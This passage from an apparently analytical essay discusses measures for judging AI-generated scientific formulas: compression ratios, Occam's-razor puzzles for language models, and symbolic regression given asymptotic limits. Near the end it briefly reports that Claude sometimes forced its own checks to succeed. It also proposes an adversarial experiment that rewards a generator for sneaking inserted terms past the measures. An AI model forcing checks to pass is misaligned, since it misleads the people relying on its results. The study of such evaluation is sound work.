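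Mao and Zou then calculated a compression ratio for each relation, which is the length of the data without the formula divided by the combined length of the formula and the remaining errors. A ratio of 1 means the formula saves nothing. They assumed that every value is written to a millionth of the data's standard deviation, which takes about 22 bits. A relation with an R² of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the variance, so it saves ½ log₂10, or 1.7 bits per value. The ratio is then 22/20.3, or 1.08, before counting the formula's length, and Mao and Zou give 1.06. Only a nearly exact relation gets a high ratio, such as 8.7 when the errors are down to a millionth of the standard deviation.

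Eight relations had ratios above 1.5. Four of them were the vis-viva law, which relates a planet's speed to its distance from the sun, for four different planets. Two concerned the spectral lines of hydrogen. The last two were identities, such as the volume of a crystal's unit cell calculated from its dimensions. Mao and Zou had labelled all eight as laws or identities before ranking the list. They put the probability that all eight would be labelled relations by chance at 3.6 × 10⁻¹². They count 13 labelled relations, but their list adds up to 14, which would raise the probability to 8.3 × 10⁻¹², still negligible.

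Of the 252 relations, 216 (86 per cent) had a ratio of 1 or less. Mao and Zou conclude that their agent had been collecting statistical regularities, although its design charter described compression as the value of all its knowledge.

The separation at the top is probably real, but the 86 per cent figure needs caution because one formula for a damped oscillation accounts for 170 of the 252 entries. If all 170 are among the 216, the share for the other relations is 46 out of 82, or 56 per cent. Mao and Zou repeated their significance test with one entry per type of formula, and the four labelled types still took the top four of 62 places, which would happen by chance with a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶.

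The ratio also hides savings that would be large in the usual comparison of description lengths. Saving 1.7 bits per value over 1,000 measurements comes to about 1,150 nats, while the best formula for the galaxy data beat MOND's Simple function by only 55.8 nats. Dividing by 22 bits per value makes the larger saving look negligible, because most of those bits record noise that no formula could predict.

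For the same reason, an established law can get a low grade. Planck's law fits the five rock-salt readings quoted earlier with a typical error of 1.6 mm, while the readings have a standard deviation of 76 mm. By the author's calculation, its ratio would be at most 1.34 even if the formula took no space, too low for the top group. Mao and Zou acknowledge that a law observed with large errors would rank as statistical until measurements improved.

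Exact data can cause the opposite mistake. Mao and Zou treat the planets' positions and speeds from NASA's Horizons system as external measurements. But Horizons calculates such values by solving the equations of gravity and fitting the solution to observations, so the vis-viva law holds in them almost by construction. The identities are exact by definition. The ratio therefore finds relations that hold precisely, whatever the reason.

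Mao and Zou did not test any limits, and their agent had no incentive to disguise a patch. Their ratio would probably miss one, because it rewards exact agreement, and a formula with a switching function reproduces the old law almost exactly within the limit.

The evidence comes from one system at a biotechnology company. The company's researchers chose the labels and did the scoring, and an AI system helped run experiments and write the paper. The researchers also registered two predictions about relations the agent has yet to accept. The easier one to test is that no future relation from the agent's protein and chemical data will exceed 1.5 unless it is an identity or a conservation law. Nobody has reported the outcome of either prediction.

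### Whether language models choose the simpler explanation

An examiner would have less work if language models preferred simple explanations. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether they do, using more than 2,000 puzzles about invented creatures. Each puzzle describes a tree of categories, leaves out some of the rules, and lists observations that the missing rules would explain. The model has to propose hypotheses, which is harder when the tree is deeper.

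They scored the answers in three ways. Weak accuracy requires the hypotheses to explain every observation, and strong accuracy requires them to match the missing rules exactly. The third score, quality, is

q = (average uses of each proposed hypothesis)/(average uses of each missing rule),

where a use is an appearance in the proof of an observation. If the hypotheses leave any observation unexplained, q is zero. Suppose that one missing rule, "all cats are cute", explains why Amy, Sally and Polly are cute. A model that proposes the rule scores 1. A model that merely repeats the three observations has three hypotheses with one use each, and scores 1/3.

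With one missing rule and the shallowest tree, the models were generally more than 80 per cent accurate on both measures. With several missing rules, adding a second level to the tree reduced accuracy from above 80 per cent to below 50 for every model in the main comparison except GPT-4o, although the average number of missing rules rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. At the fourth level, each model still explained all the observations in at least 20 per cent of the puzzles, but very few of those explanations were the simplest. The newer reasoning models o3 and GPT-5.4, added in a later version of the paper, did better, but they also explained the observations more often than they found the simplest explanation, and their strong accuracy still fell with deeper trees.

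In one common error, the model repeated an observation as a hypothesis, which resembles inserting a limit into a theory. The hypothesis is correct but explains nothing beyond that observation. Quality penalises this directly because it counts how often each hypothesis is used. Description length penalises it only for the length that the extra hypotheses add.

The score counts hypotheses without measuring their length, so an author could exploit it by combining several unrelated claims into one hypothesis, which would raise the average number of uses. This hardly matters in these puzzles, because the missing rules all have simple standard forms, but it could matter for a physical theory, which has no such form.

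Sun and Saparov also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on their puzzles. Its strong accuracy rose by 11 percentage points on the shallowest trees but by only 1.5 on the deepest. The puzzles contain no equations or limits, so the results are only indirect evidence about models that write physical theories. Still, they suggest that a language model may produce redundant assumptions without intending to pass a test.

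### Programs that receive the limits in advance

Researchers gave limits to equation-finding programs before language models could do this work. For each unknown formula, the 2019 system in *Neural-Guided Symbolic Regression with Asymptotic Constraints* received five data points and two limits, the power of x that dominates near zero and the power that dominates when x is very large. It found 71 per cent of the formulas in its main test. The best competing method, an evolutionary search that received the same information, found 23 per cent. The system's success rate fell to 32 and then 17 per cent on formulas with more extreme powers than any in its training data.

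One example shows how little the two limits determine. The target was a formula for the energy between particles,

U = 1/x + x + (x − 1)²,

which behaves like 1/x near zero and like x² at large x. The neural system found it. The evolutionary search returned 1/x + x², which has both limits but is wrong by x − 1 everywhere else. At x = 9 the error is 8. Without the limits the same search returned 2x, which fitted the five data points better and was much further off at large x. The limits therefore improved predictions outside the data even when the formula was wrong.

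The 2019 system did not represent derivations. It scored formulas by their errors on the data and in the two powers, so a formula that matched both counted as a success however it did so. The turbulence program of Wang and colleagues has the same gap.

Newer tests of AI systems require more than a matching limit. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI*, cite several, among them PhySense, which includes reasoning about limiting cases, and LLM-SRBench, which tests whether a model can discover equations rather than recall them. They propose stating separately, for each measurable quantity, where an approximation is valid.

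Their example is a weight on a spring in a thick liquid, which someone pulls aside and releases from rest. In suitable units its position x obeys

εx″ + x′ + x = 0,

where ε is small if the weight has little inertia. Dropping the first term gives the approximate solution e^(−τ), where τ is time. For small ε this is accurate for the position, with an error below 0.05 as long as ε is less than 0.065. But it gives a starting speed of −1, and the true starting speed is zero however small ε becomes. An examiner who checked only the position would report that the limit holds, and one who checked the speed from the start would report that it fails.

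This would help detect some inserted limits, because an author who builds in the right values for one quantity may get another wrong. It would not help if the author inserted the whole old law, because all the old quantities follow from it. The preprint is as recent as Mao and Zou's, and its evidence comes from solvable models, small neural networks and simulations. Nee and colleagues offer it as reference material for later tests of language models.

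### No test against a determined author

None of the experiments described here or in the earlier sections tests description length, parameter counts or ablation against a generator that is trying to defeat them, though such an experiment may exist elsewhere. Without one, nobody can quantify how often a capable author would get an inserted term past all three.

None of the available evidence comes from an AI system that was trying to defeat these measures. The language models that proposed theories of dark energy for Alexander and colleagues were trying to fit the data well, not to get around AIC. Mao and Zou's agent was not told that its formulas would be graded by compression. Claude came closest, because it was trying to get its checks to succeed and sometimes forced them to. But its work was checked by an expert who read the derivation, and nobody scored its drafts with any of the three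 measures.

A proper experiment would need formulas whose origin the organisers know, some with a derived limit and some with an inserted one. The generator would be rewarded for getting inserted terms past the measures, and the examiners would not know which formulas were which. The organisers would count wrongly flagged formulas as well as missed ones, since a measure that flags every formula would catch every inserted term. Schwartz's drafts could provide a small first set, because he knows which errors they contained and how he found them.
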